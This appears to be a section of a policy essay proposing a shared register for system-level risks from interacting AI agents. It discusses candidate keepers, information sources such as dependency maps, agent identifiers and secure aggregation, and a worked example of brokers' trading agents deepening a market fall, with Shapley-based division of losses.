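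AI safety and security institutes have the technical staff that most departments lack. In *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Mohanty (2026) argues that these institutes should lead the work on standards for identifying agents and tracing responsibility among them. But the institutes mainly test models before or soon after release, and tests of a single model can't show what 200 companies' agents will do together. An institute that found a dangerous pattern could publish it or call the developer, but couldn't require anyone to act on it.

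The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, could act on some of the risks it recorded. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order restrictions and impose fines. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a risk, so a register kept there would have a clear source of entries. But these powers apply to models and their developers. If a risk came from two hospital groups' purchasing limits or a marketplace's rules, the office would have to persuade someone else to act.

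A standards body would be better suited to writing rules than to keeping a register. It could write a common rule for agents that buy from the same limited stock, as aviation's standards bodies did for collision avoidance, but it wouldn't know whether deployers were following it. An industry consortium would know more, because its members could pool their agents' logs. This might work well for risks that hurt every member, such as a compromised tool, but it would be unsuitable for pricing risks, because competition law is meant to stop competitors from sharing their prices.

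An international body has the reach needed to cover agents on the open internet, which interact across borders. It wouldn't need legal powers if its members had committed to act on the register's entries, as the Financial Stability Board shows. The Board's members have strong reasons to make that commitment, because a banking crisis in one country can ruin banks in another. Governments may not yet see a similar shared danger in AI agents, and some of the countries with the most capable models are rivals.

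These weaknesses suggest dividing the work. A national AI institute could keep the register and assess the entries, while sector regulators and government departments took responsibility for them as owners. Each owner would have to act on its entries or explain why it had not, as the European Systemic Risk Board requires, so the institute would not need powers over banks, hospitals or marketplaces. An entry that no regulator could own, such as the compromised tool, would go to a lead department until the government found or created a better owner. The arrangement would cover only one country, but institutes in different countries could exchange entries before their governments agreed on anything more formal.

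Such a register would also need a threshold for including risks. The wholesaler or the marketplace can handle one empty glove warehouse. The problem would become system-level if ordering agents were emptying warehouses in many regions, or if the same behaviour appeared in fuel and food.

### Objections to a shared register

Existing regulators may be enough. They have legal powers, experienced staff and rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses, and another register would add to their paperwork. Mohanty expects existing regulation to deal with many of the risks from agents. The Bank of England held a similar view for years, according to Seers's Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

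For risks within one sector, this objection is mostly right, and a regulator could add interaction risks to the records it already keeps. But Breeden now doubts that the existing financial rules are sufficient, because they weren't written with autonomous agents in mind and a person can't realistically approve every action. The objection is also weaker when one cause affects several sectors. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A bad update to a widely used AI model could similarly disrupt agents in several sectors at once. Even if the aviation, health and financial regulators each recorded their part of it accurately, none of them would be responsible for checking how many sectors depend on one supplier.

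Another worry is that a shared list dilutes responsibility, because everyone on it can expect someone else to act. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of *n* authorities could deal with a risk at a cost *c*, and each of them gains *b* if somebody does. A single authority would act whenever *b* is greater than *c*. With several, each is torn between acting and waiting only if the chance that all the others do nothing is exactly *c*/*b*. If each does nothing with probability *q*, then

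*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody acts is *q*ⁿ.

If the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit each authority gets when any of them acts, the chance that nobody acts is 4% with two authorities, 13% with five and 17% with ten. Real authorities can talk to each other, which should help, but the calculation shows why ten names beside an entry aren't reassuring.

The remedy is to name one owner for each entry, as EASA does for each action, and to list the other parties as contributors. This works less well if no single authority can control the risk. The owner would then have to keep the entry open until the other parties had accepted their share, as on the railways.

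Entries can also give false comfort. The Financial Policy Committee had examined the funds' weakness in 2018, but the Bank still had to rescue the bond market in 2022. Aviation specialists had recorded the fault in the collision-avoidance software two years before the Überlingen crash. In both cases, people who read the record could have believed that someone was dealing with the problem.

An act-or-explain duty would reduce this danger by forcing an authority to say publicly when it had chosen to do nothing. It wouldn't remove the danger, because the authority could keep giving explanations for years without acting. The keeper could also mark entries that have no working control, so that readers could count them. If half the entries were marked, the register would be embarrassing, which would be a reason to think it fairly honest.

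The objection that I would expect most regulators to raise is that the evidence is too thin.

Barr said that firms don't yet use generative AI widely for autonomous trading, and Breeden said that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia hinder an agent-driven run. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected their agents deliberately. Working on hypothetical failures also leaves staff less time for actual ones, and Breeden's most immediate concern was cyberattacks.

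Reid and colleagues reply that shared identity systems, halts and monitoring are cheaper to build while open environments are still forming, and may be impossible to add once large numbers of agents depend on something else. That is a plausible forecast, but acting on it by building a worldwide identity system would be expensive, whereas writing a register entry costs very little. The present evidence justifies recording and monitoring these risks, but not yet the most expensive controls. A central bank could, for example, assign an owner to the risk of agent-driven bank runs now and monitor it until agents can move a set share of deposits without asking their customers.

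## Where would a shared register get its information?

To track how much money agents can move without asking, a central bank would need a figure from every bank, and each bank would have to know which transfers an agent had made. Somebody already holds most of the facts that a shared register needs, but it is rarely the register's keeper. In the glove case, they are spread like this:

| What the keeper needs to know | In the glove case | Who knows it now |
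|---|---|---|
| Which agents are deployed | Two ordering agents, each with a limit of 60 pallets | Each hospital group, for its own agent |
| What the agents depend on | A model and the wholesaler's stock figures | The deployers in part, and the developer for its own model |
| Whom the agents deal with | The same wholesaler | The wholesaler, though it may not know which buyers are agents |
| What has gone wrong | A clinic has no gloves | The clinic, which doesn't know why |

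### Maps of shared dependencies

Hammond and colleagues suggest adding records of the whole AI ecosystem to the usual documentation for single systems. One such record is the "ecosystem graph", which Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2023. It maps how datasets, models and products depend on one another.

Suppose 50 hospitals buy ordering agents from five suppliers, ten hospitals to each, and four of the suppliers build on the same model. A bad update to that model would reach 40 hospitals, or 80%, even though each supplier serves only 20%. The register's keeper could discover this by asking each hospital which supplier it uses and each supplier which model it builds on, without seeing any orders.

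*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes that financial firms disclose the data and models they share. In its simulation, several firms trained trading agents on overlapping data with similar goals. The correlation between the firms' positions stayed about the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of simultaneous heavy losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. A supervisor watching only the correlation would have missed this increase, but a map of the firms' shared data and models would have shown the overlap from the start.

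A map includes only disclosed links. The two models with nearly identical errors in Kim and colleagues' study came from different companies with no known public connection, so a map would probably have shown them as independent. Maps also go out of date, especially for agents that keep learning after deployment. For those agents, Hammond and colleagues point to "reward reports", Gilbert and colleagues' format for documenting systems that continue to adapt.

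### Tests across companies

Testing can find similarities that nobody has disclosed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compares models by giving them the same market scenarios. For each model, the researchers fit an equation that predicts its trades from the observable facts of the scenario. They then check whether the equations' errors are correlated across models. If they are, adding more agents won't average out the shared tendency. An AI institute could run this test without any firm's records, though a deployer's instructions might make its agent behave differently from the model tested without them.

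Joint tests between different companies' agents would reveal more. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial sensitivity to be an obstacle, and suggest that governments could help developers coordinate, for example through AI safety institutes. The number of tests is another difficulty. If ten developers each update their model every two months, retesting every updated agent against the other nine would take 540 tests a year. The keeper would have to choose the pairs that interact most often or could do the most harm.

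### Identifying agents and watching them interact

An agent identifier can work like a signature. The deployer keeps a secret digital key and lists a matching public key in a directory. The agent signs its messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the directory. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would require agents to have such an identifier to enter a market, including any agents created by other agents. The directory would connect each agent to the verified legal identity of its owner. The glove wholesaler could then have seen that ten agents belonged to three buyers. Similarly, EU rules already require investment firms to state in their trade reports which person or algorithm made the investment decision.

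*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) also describes identifiers that need no central directory, including a disposable kind for temporary tasks. These would be little use for counting buyers, because one buyer could create a thousand.

The same paper recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A hospital group could in principle prove that its agent's limit was no higher than 40 pallets while keeping the exact number private. These proofs can also prevent observers from connecting an agent's dealings over time. That protects users from tracking, but it could also stop the register's keeper from finding out whether one buyer is behind several rushes on gloves. A directory could reveal an agent's owner to the keeper and show trading partners only that a verified owner exists.

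Once agents have identities, a platform operator can record who deals with whom. "Distributional AGI Safety" recommends continuously tracking transactions, dependencies and flows of information to find the agents or services that many others rely on. "Virtual Agent Economies" proposes three levels of oversight. On a glove marketplace, software would flag an unusual run of early orders, a second automated system would pause them and collect the relevant records, and staff would review only the hardest cases. Those records would be valuable to a register because they would show both agents' orders in sequence. However, both proposals are meant for markets partly closed off from the outside world, and many agents work on the open internet.

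Sometimes the data exist and nobody has analysed them. In some live trading contests, anyone can verify AI agents' trades on a public blockchain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that had applied a standard measure of herding to those trades. It isn't obvious whether the agents herd, because language-model agents herded less than people did in Federal Reserve experiments. The survey recommends that supervisors request a standard set of records from every firm, so that they can compare agents without relying on the agents' own explanations.

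### Can an incident form describe a shared failure?

In the glove case, both agents worked as intended and no single organisation was at fault. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare three official or proposed reporting frameworks and add a template of their own. None of the four was designed around this kind of event, but some could record it better than others:

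| Framework | What it covers about the AI systems involved | How well the glove shortage would fit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One product's database ID, serial number and software version, and what went wrong with it | Poorly, because nothing went wrong with either agent |
| CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University | Detailed technical documents on each model | Partly, because the documents describe models and not their encounters |
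| OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | How people were using the system, its autonomy, and whether several systems interacted | Better, because the reporter can say that two agents were involved |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | A section that reporters can repeat for each system, with a field for interactions | Best, though several fields would still cause trouble |

The first hospital group could describe both agents in Sidhu and colleagues' template. But each agent's section includes the model's name and version, and the group wouldn't know which model the other agent runs on. The list of suspected causes includes faults in data, models and systems, user behaviour and "external factors", but not the interaction between systems. The template defines the incident's end date as the day the systems returned to normal functioning, but neither agent had stopped functioning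 normally. Adding options for interactions and for "no system at fault" would solve most of this.

Getting anyone to file the report is harder. The hospital groups suffered no harm, and the clinic doesn't know that AI was involved. The EU's AI Act and the OECD's framework both define an incident by harm that has already happened, so a month in which the warehouse almost ran out wouldn't count. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses with AI.

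If both hospital groups did file reports, someone would have to notice that the reports described the same event. Under the template, the body that receives a first report gives it an ID for the reporter to use in any follow-up, so two groups that reported separately would get different IDs. Staff could match the reports by date and wholesaler, but the accounts might still conflict. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which discusses reporting security incidents that involve agents, notes that there may be no single true account of an incident. The register's keeper should therefore keep both accounts.

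### Measuring correlation without collecting clients' trades

Firms might be more willing to contribute if nobody could see their individual figures. Kohli proposed a way to do this in October 2026, for the wealth-management platforms whose AI agents were the subject of the simulated stock market. It measures how far clients' agents trade alike:

1. Each platform takes each client's net trade for the day, divides it by the usual size of that client's trades, and trims extreme values.
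2. The platform adds up the results to get a single number.
3. The platforms combine their numbers by a method called secure aggregation, which hides each platform's contribution.
4. The supervisor receives only the total for the market, plus some random noise that makes it hard to tell whether any particular client is included.

To carry out the third step, pairs of platforms commonly agree on secret numbers that cancel out. Suppose three platforms have true figures of −40, −25 and 5, which add up to −60. The first two platforms agree on 700, and the second and third agree on 300. The first adds 700 and sends 660. The second subtracts 700, adds 300 and sends −425. The third subtracts 300 and sends −295. Each number they send looks meaningless by itself, but together they add up to −60.

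If *N* clients trade independently, most of their trades cancel out and the square of the daily total, *S*², averages about *N*. If they all trade alike, it averages about *N*². The supervisor can therefore estimate how many independent investors the clients resemble:

effective number of investors = *N*²/(average of *S*²)

With 1,000 clients, an average of 1,000 gives 1,000 independent investors, and an average of 500,000 gives only two.

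The noise has little effect on the estimate when there are many clients. At the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, it changed the estimate by a median of 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with ten million. The main source of error is the limited number of days of data. Even without noise, the standard error is about √(2/*T*) of the estimate after *T* days, if each day's total is independent of the last. That is 4% after five years of trading, 9% after one year and 31% after one month. A supervisor could accurately measure how alike agents had been over several years, but would be slow to notice that they had recently become more alike.

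Data on how similar the agents' trades are would also be of limited use. In the simulated markets that Kohli held back for testing, the correlation between agents' trades explained about 1% of the variation in later sell-offs. Kohli's index of the agents' combined trading was a far better predictor, and platforms could submit the totals used to calculate it in the same way.

Keeping each platform's contribution secret has drawbacks. The supervisor would have trouble finding out if a platform submitted a false figure, and couldn't tell from a worrying total alone who should act. The method also needs many participants. If the two hospital groups pooled their limits and published the total of 120 pallets, each could subtract its own 60 and learn the other's limit. Adding enough noise to prevent that would make the total useless. In a small market, it would be simpler for both groups to tell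 a trusted third party their limits.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

After the 2010 Flash Crash, US regulators took the opposite approach and set out to collect every order. The investigation had been slow partly because each exchange kept its own records, so nobody could easily follow one customer's orders across markets. Twenty days after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers report each order, change, cancellation and trade by the next morning, and the system links these reports into a history of each order, starting with the customer.

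The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 but left the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, to design and run the database. The SEC approved their plan in 2016. Their first contractor missed the 2017 deadline, and they replaced it in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020, and the part covering customers' details came into full use only in 2024, 14 years after the crash.

The central system was originally expected to cost around $50 million a year to run, but its 2025 budget was about $250 million. Exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for dividing the cost.

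Privacy caused another dispute. The original plan would have put the name, address, date of birth and social security number of nearly every American investor in one database. Critics warned of hackers and government surveillance. The SEC dropped social security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020. A group of investors sued in 2024, arguing that the collection was an unconstitutional search. The SEC dropped names and addresses in 2025.

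The SEC now wants to take over the database itself. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported in August that the SEC was reviewing the system after FINRA and SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, called for changes to its funding and oversight. The proposal that followed in November would transfer responsibility from 29 exchanges and associations to the SEC, with money from Congress instead of the industry (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Firms would report much the same data directly to the SEC. SIFMA supports the plan (Traders Magazine, *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The proposal is open for public comment until 25 January 2027, so the present arrangement still applies.

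Public money would end the argument among the firms, though the budget would then depend on Congress. Hammond and colleagues expect private firms to provide too few tools for reporting incidents and monitoring agents, which may justify government support.

Even this database does not cover the market where the 2010 crash began. It covers shares and options (Doherty, 2026, *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*), but the investment firm's algorithm was selling stock-index futures, which a different regulator oversees. The database also records orders without the models or instructions behind them, so investigators could use it to find out who sold first but would have to ask the firms why they sold.

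For AI agents, a similar record of every message and transaction would cost far more and raise worse privacy problems. The map of suppliers and models would be a better place to start, because its entries change less often and contain nothing about customers.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died.

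The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. NASA took over the reports in 1976, because it had the expertise to understand them and no power to punish anyone. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports. NASA's staff may phone the person who sent a report for more detail before they remove the names and warn the industry about hazards. The FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions. NASA has received more than two million reports.

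The reports often explain why someone made a mistake, which an audit trail can't do. They can also cover near misses. But reporting is voluntary, so nobody can calculate from the reports how often a hazard occurs. If reports about one cockpit warning doubled, the warning might have become more confusing, or pilots might have heard that NASA was interested in it.

A similar scheme would let the analyst at the glove wholesaler report that two buyers' agents keep triggering each other, without having to prove anything or name an owner. Protection would be harder to arrange than in aviation, though. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the regulator can promise not to take. The analyst could lose a job, so the scheme would have to protect employees from their employers.

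### Why firms withhold information

A firm may have several good reasons to keep quiet. Each has a remedy that regulators or industries already use, at some cost:

| The firm's worry | Remedy | Existing example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator may punish it | Waive penalties for prompt reports | NASA's aviation reports | Some violations go unpunished |
| Injured people may use the report in court | Make the report inadmissible as evidence | US hospitals' safety reports, under a 2005 law | Injured people must find their evidence elsewhere |
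| Rivals may learn its trade secrets | Let a neutral body pool the data and return only totals | American airlines' flight data, since 2007 | Outsiders can't check the totals |
| It may look more dangerous than its rivals | Make every firm report | US crashes involving automated vehicles, since 2021 | Firms with better monitoring still report more |
| Sharing may break competition law | Exempt narrowly defined information | Cyber threats, under a 2015 US law | A wide exemption could shelter a cartel |

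Liability is harder to settle when several agents cause a harm together. Hammond and colleagues point out that it may be unclear who is liable for even one agent's actions, let alone how to divide responsibility among several. They suggest that the existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help with the division, because it lets an injured party recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible. If the clinic spent £10,000 on emergency supplies and a court held both hospital groups responsible, the clinic could collect the full amount from the group that had filed a report, and that group would have to pursue the other for its share. This is good for the clinic, but it discourages either group from reporting first. A regulator can waive its own fines but not the clinic's claim, so keeping the report out of court would take legislation like the 2005 hospital law.

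Compulsory reporting solves only part of the reputation problem. The American road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so no company can look better by staying silent. But a company whose cars automatically send back crash data learns of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. Similarly, if two wholesalers' agents failed equally often and only one wholesaler checked its logs, that wholesaler would report more incidents. The keeper could reduce the unfairness by publishing how each firm looks for failures alongside the number it finds.

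Competition law is the most awkward obstacle, because details that would help a keeper assess a pricing risk would often help a cartel too. As with German petrol prices, the danger arises when rivals can read what firms report to an authority. Guidance from the 1990s normally let rival American health-care firms take part in a price survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure and none made up more than a quarter of it. The Justice Department withdrew that guidance in 2023, partly because officials thought that modern algorithms could extract more information from old or combined data. The keeper of a register that publishes totals should therefore assume that both people and pricing agents will read them.

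None of these remedies helps with facts that a firm never recorded. The shop that paid compensation to 1,000 customers' agents might be willing to report those payments, but if its complaints form doesn't record whether a person or an agent filled it in, the shop could report only that its costs had risen.

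## What would a usable entry look like?

If a shared register had included a field for the number of complaints that came from agents, the shop would have had a reason to start counting them. The fields in an entry influence which facts firms collect, and the usual fields leave out much of what matters in an interaction risk. For example, each risk in GovTech's register shows a description, references and recommended controls. Those fields are enough for a reader who runs the whole system, but each reader of a shared entry runs only part of it.

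### Three brokers in a falling market

Suppose three brokers, A, B and C, let customers have AI agents manage their share portfolios. A's and B's agents run on the same hosted model, and C's run on a model from another developer. A pension fund sells a large block of one company's shares, and the price slips. Agents at A and B sell to protect their customers, which lowers the price further, and soon C's agents sell too.

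*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested a very similar situation. The study gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and recorded what each did after prices moved. With no news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the holding was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall, but sold in up to a third of cases when its holding was already losing money.

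They then simulated a market in one share, with hundreds of agents that followed these habits and each made a decision every four minutes. Other investors bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value. A block sale that lowered the price by 2.6% on its own led to a crash of at least 5% in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, and in 94% with 300. A bigger sale that lowered the price by 9.2% on its own led to a fall of 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 12.8% with a mixture of all three models.

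### The shared entry

The entry below is an illustration. The percentages come from Wang and Saxena's simulation, and everything else is fictional.

| Field | Shared entry 12: agents at several brokers sell into the same fall |
|---|---|
| Sequence | (1) A large sale lowers a share's price. (2) Agents whose customers are now losing money sell their whole holdings. (3) The price falls further. (4) More customers are losing money, so more agents sell |
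| Conditions | Many agents hold the same share, respond to falls in the same way and decide within minutes of each other, while few other investors are buying |
| Who can see it | Each broker: its own agents' holdings. The exchange: all orders, but not which come from agents. Nobody: all three brokers' holdings together |
| Who can act | Brokers can halt their agents, the exchange can pause trading, developers can change their models, and the regulator can make brokers act |
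| Coordinating owner | Head of market oversight at the market regulator |
| Impact | A 9.2% fall could become a fall of 12.8% to 17.3% |
| Likelihood | Open, because nobody knows how many agents hold the same share. Brokers will report this by 31 March 2027 |
| Evidence | Step 2: tests of three models. Steps 3 and 4: simulation. No known case with AI agents |
| Early warning | Agents' combined holding of a share passes a quarter of what the market can absorb in ten minutes |
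| Controls | Each broker halts any agent that has lost 3%, without selling its shares, and halts all its agents for ten minutes after a sudden fall |
| Review | A new model version, a new broker, faster decisions, changed instructions, or 30 June 2027 |
| Status | Open. A and C have accepted their controls, and B has not replied |

The sequence replaces the usual one-line description because a control that helps at one step can cause harm at another. A broker who read only that customers might lose money in a crash would probably add a stop-loss, a standing order to sell once the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents a stop-loss at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. Halting the agents at the same 3% loss, without selling, prevented them from deepening the larger crash at all. The sequence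 would let the broker's staff see that a stop-loss repeats step 2.

The conditions should be checkable, and "same model" is too narrow. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* compared seven models and found that more capable ones traded more alike, while having the same provider made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the test could have missed a provider effect, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. But a broker that switched providers to get off the register would be relying on weak evidence.

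Similar behaviour isn't always harmful, either. In the same paper's simulated market, adding more language-model agents brought the price closer to the share's true value when their information was accurate. When every agent read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times their level with only random traders. The entry therefore lists as a condition that agents respond similarly to price falls, not that they behave similarly in general.

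The entry needs separate fields for who can see the risk and who can act on it, because they may be different parties. "Nobody" should be an acceptable answer in both. In this entry, though, brokers can do a good deal, because the two halts depend only on prices and holdings, which brokers already have. According to Wang and Saxena, American rules require brokers with direct market access to block orders above preset limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders, so the regulator may not need new powers. However, none of the 15 academic designs for trading agents they reviewed describes a halt that works without waiting for the language model, and one design took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

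The coordinating owner answers for the whole entry, while each control has its own owner, as in the Australian government's guidance. The regulator can't stop A's agents in the middle of an afternoon, but it can insist that A has a working way to halt them and reject a control that would make things worse elsewhere. Its authority covers the brokers and the exchange, but not necessarily the developers. In Britain, the regime for critical third parties could extend that authority to any developer the Treasury designated. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) stressed in November that the authorities should keep putting this regime into operation, because firms increasingly rely on the same technology suppliers.

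### Evidence, warnings and reviews

Each step in the sequence needs its own evidence grade. Wang and Saxena measured step 2 directly, though with short prompts instead of real brokers' agents. The evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes from simulation. Step 3 also has some support from real markets. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds amplified a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections by reducing their borrowing, though those sellers weren't AI agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls simultaneous exits plausible but found no studies of how groups of these agents affect markets at scale, a gap that Wang and Saxena's simulation has since partly filled.

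A second simulation with the same design wouldn't improve the grade much. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends looking for agreement between different methods, because each has its own weaknesses. The regulator could raise the grade for steps 3 and 4 if trading records from a real fall or the central banks' own tests of herding showed the same pattern.

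A count of agents would be a misleading early warning, because the dangerous number depends on how much selling the market can absorb. In the simulation, the smaller block sale was 120,000 shares over ten minutes. 200 DeepSeek agents, which together held half that many shares, turned the sale into a crash in a third of runs, and 300 agents, which held three quarters as many, did so in nearly every run. The illustrative entry sets its warning at the point where agents hold a quarter as many shares as the block sale, before crashes become common, but a real threshold would need data from the actual market. The regulator could also check whether agents sell after ordinary small falls, which happen often enough to study without waiting for a crash.

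Events that force a review should include changes that look minor to the firm making them. Wang and Saxena gave each agent one of five investing styles by adding a sentence to its instructions. The Luna agents had previously ignored price falls, but the momentum traders among them now sold, and 400 Luna agents turned the smaller block sale into a crash in every run. In another variation, DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, which a broker's staff would probably have described as a faster service, and the larger crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%.

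An entry still needs a fixed review date, because nobody can list every relevant change in advance. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden has told policymakers to expect "more frequent technology surprises", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

### Recording likelihood without a single score

Wang and Saxena's results depended heavily on small samples of the models' behaviour. They had asked each model nine times what it would do in each market situation. To test the effect of this, they redrew those answers at random 30 times and reran the market. Leaving out the most extreme results, the chance that the smaller block sale became a crash ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents.

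On a five-point scale, a risk manager might reasonably give a 3 to a risk whose estimated likelihood ranges from 0% to 100%. A risk with a well-measured likelihood of 50% would also get a 3. If the organisation applied controls only to risks that scored at least 4, as in GovTech's worked example, neither risk would get any, although the organisation knows almost nothing about how likely the first one is.

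It helps to separate how often the trigger happens from what the agents then do:

expected crashes a year = triggering sales a year × chance that agents turn one into a crash

If the exchange's records showed six triggering sales a year, and 300 DeepSeek agents held the share, the entry could give a range of 6 × 0.4 to 6 × 1, or 2.4 to 6 crashes a year. The exchange can measure the number of triggering sales fairly well, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the chance that each one causes a crash. The range applies only to 300 agents. With 200, the central estimate would be 6 × 0.32, or about two crashes a year. Investors would notice crashes that frequent, so real agents presumably don't yet hold enough of any share to cause them.

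Since nobody knows the real number of agents, the illustrative entry leaves the likelihood open. An open field is acceptable if the entry also gives the reason, the people who can supply the missing fact and a deadline. Without those, readers can't tell an open field from one that somebody forgot to fill in.

Under a useful test in the European Commission's railway regulation, minor changes in the assumptions behind an estimate of this kind should not lead to significantly different safety requirements. Here, such changes greatly alter the likelihood but not the choice of controls. Wang and Saxena tried 15 versions of the market, with changes such as faster decisions, fewer buyers or mixed models. With both halts in place, 400 agents never deepened a fall by more than about 1.1 percentage points. The regulator can therefore be definite about the controls even though the likelihood remains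 uncertain.

The controls have a downside. Even in a calm hour, the halt after sudden falls stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. If the downside had been very large, the regulator would have needed a better estimate of the likelihood before requiring the halts.

### Dividing a shared loss

The brokers will want to know how much of the risk is theirs. Suppose customers and other investors would lose £1 million if any one broker's agents sold alone. If A's and B's agents sold together, the loss would be £6 million, because those two brokers' agents respond alike. If C's agents sold with only A's or only B's, the loss would be £2 million. If all three brokers' agents sold, it would be £9 million. Each broker's own register would show £1 million, so the three registers would total £3 million, which is £6 million less than the loss if all three sold.

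The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the full £9 million. It adds the brokers one at a time, records how much each addition increases the loss, and averages the results over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds (£m) | B adds (£m) | C adds (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 7 | 1 |
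| C, B, A | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 1.67 |

The shares add up to £9 million, apart from rounding. A and B have larger shares than C, although each broker's agents would do the same damage alone.

In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) proposed this method for dividing the risk of a banking crisis among banks. They applied it to 20 large international institutions, using each one's size, its probability of default and how closely its fortunes followed those of the others. None of these factors alone was a good enough guide to an institution's share of the risk. The institution with the fourth-largest share was among the smallest but comparatively likely to default. In *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) later proved that a bank's share grows more than proportionally with its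 size, other things being equal.

The method also works well when people disagree about the losses. Suppose the regulator thinks it equally plausible that A and B together would lose £4 million and all three £6 million, with the other figures unchanged. Those figures give shares of £2.33 million each for A and B and £1.33 million for C. Averaging the two sets of shares gives £3 million each for A and B and £1.5 million for C, the same result as applying the method to the averaged losses. Tarashev and colleagues still advise policymakers not to rely too heavily on exact figures, and suggest sorting institutions into a few broad groups.

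The method needs a loss estimate for every possible group of firms. That means seven estimates for three brokers and 1,048,575 for 20. Researchers can reduce the work by sampling, as *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does to divide responsibility among agents' actions in simulations. But the regulator has never observed a market where only A's and C's agents were trading, so even a small sample would consist mostly of simulated losses.

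Leaving firms out can distort the shares as well. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) found that shares calculated from a small panel of the most visible agents differed from those calculated from the full population, and that rescaling them couldn't always correct this. A regulator with data from only the best-known brokers could therefore get the shares wrong even among those brokers.

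Averaging over every order is also a choice. If A's agents always decide first, the orders in which A joins last may never occur. Garratt, Webber and Willison use a more general version for banks, in which the order matters (*Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*).

Most importantly for a register, a firm's share of the loss doesn't measure how much of the loss it could prevent. If A withdrew its agents, the loss would fall from £9 million to £2 million, a saving nearly twice A's share. The developer of A's and B's model has no share because it doesn't trade, but if it could make the agents respond independently, so that the three brokers' losses simply added up, the total would fall to £3 million. The regulator should therefore assign the controls according to who can act. The shares are more suitable for dividing costs. If monitoring the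 brokers' combined holdings cost £54,000 a year, A and B could pay £22,000 each and C £10,000.

### Linked entries and how they fail

Each party also needs an entry in its own register, so that its own managers and auditors check whether it is doing its part. A linked entry records the party's share of the work and points to the shared entry:

| Whose register | What the linked entry covers | The party's control | When it must tell the coordinating owner |
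|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of A's and B's model | How readily the model sells into a fall | Test each version on falling prices | Before releasing a version that sells more |
| Broker A | Its agents' holdings, instructions and timing | Halt its agents without selling | Before changing any of these |
| Exchange | Sudden falls in the shares it lists | Pause trading and run joint tests | After any pause |
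| Market regulator | The chance that it fails to coordinate the others | Collect holdings and check every broker's halt | The regulator's own board, if a report is late |

B, C and C's developer would have similar entries. The regulator needs a linked entry in its own corporate register because the coordinating owner can neglect the work too.

Duplication is the simplest way for this arrangement to fail. If the three brokers and the exchange each copied the £9 million loss into their registers, someone who added up the registers would get £36 million. Only the shared entry should contain the total loss, and each linked entry should contain that party's own exposure.

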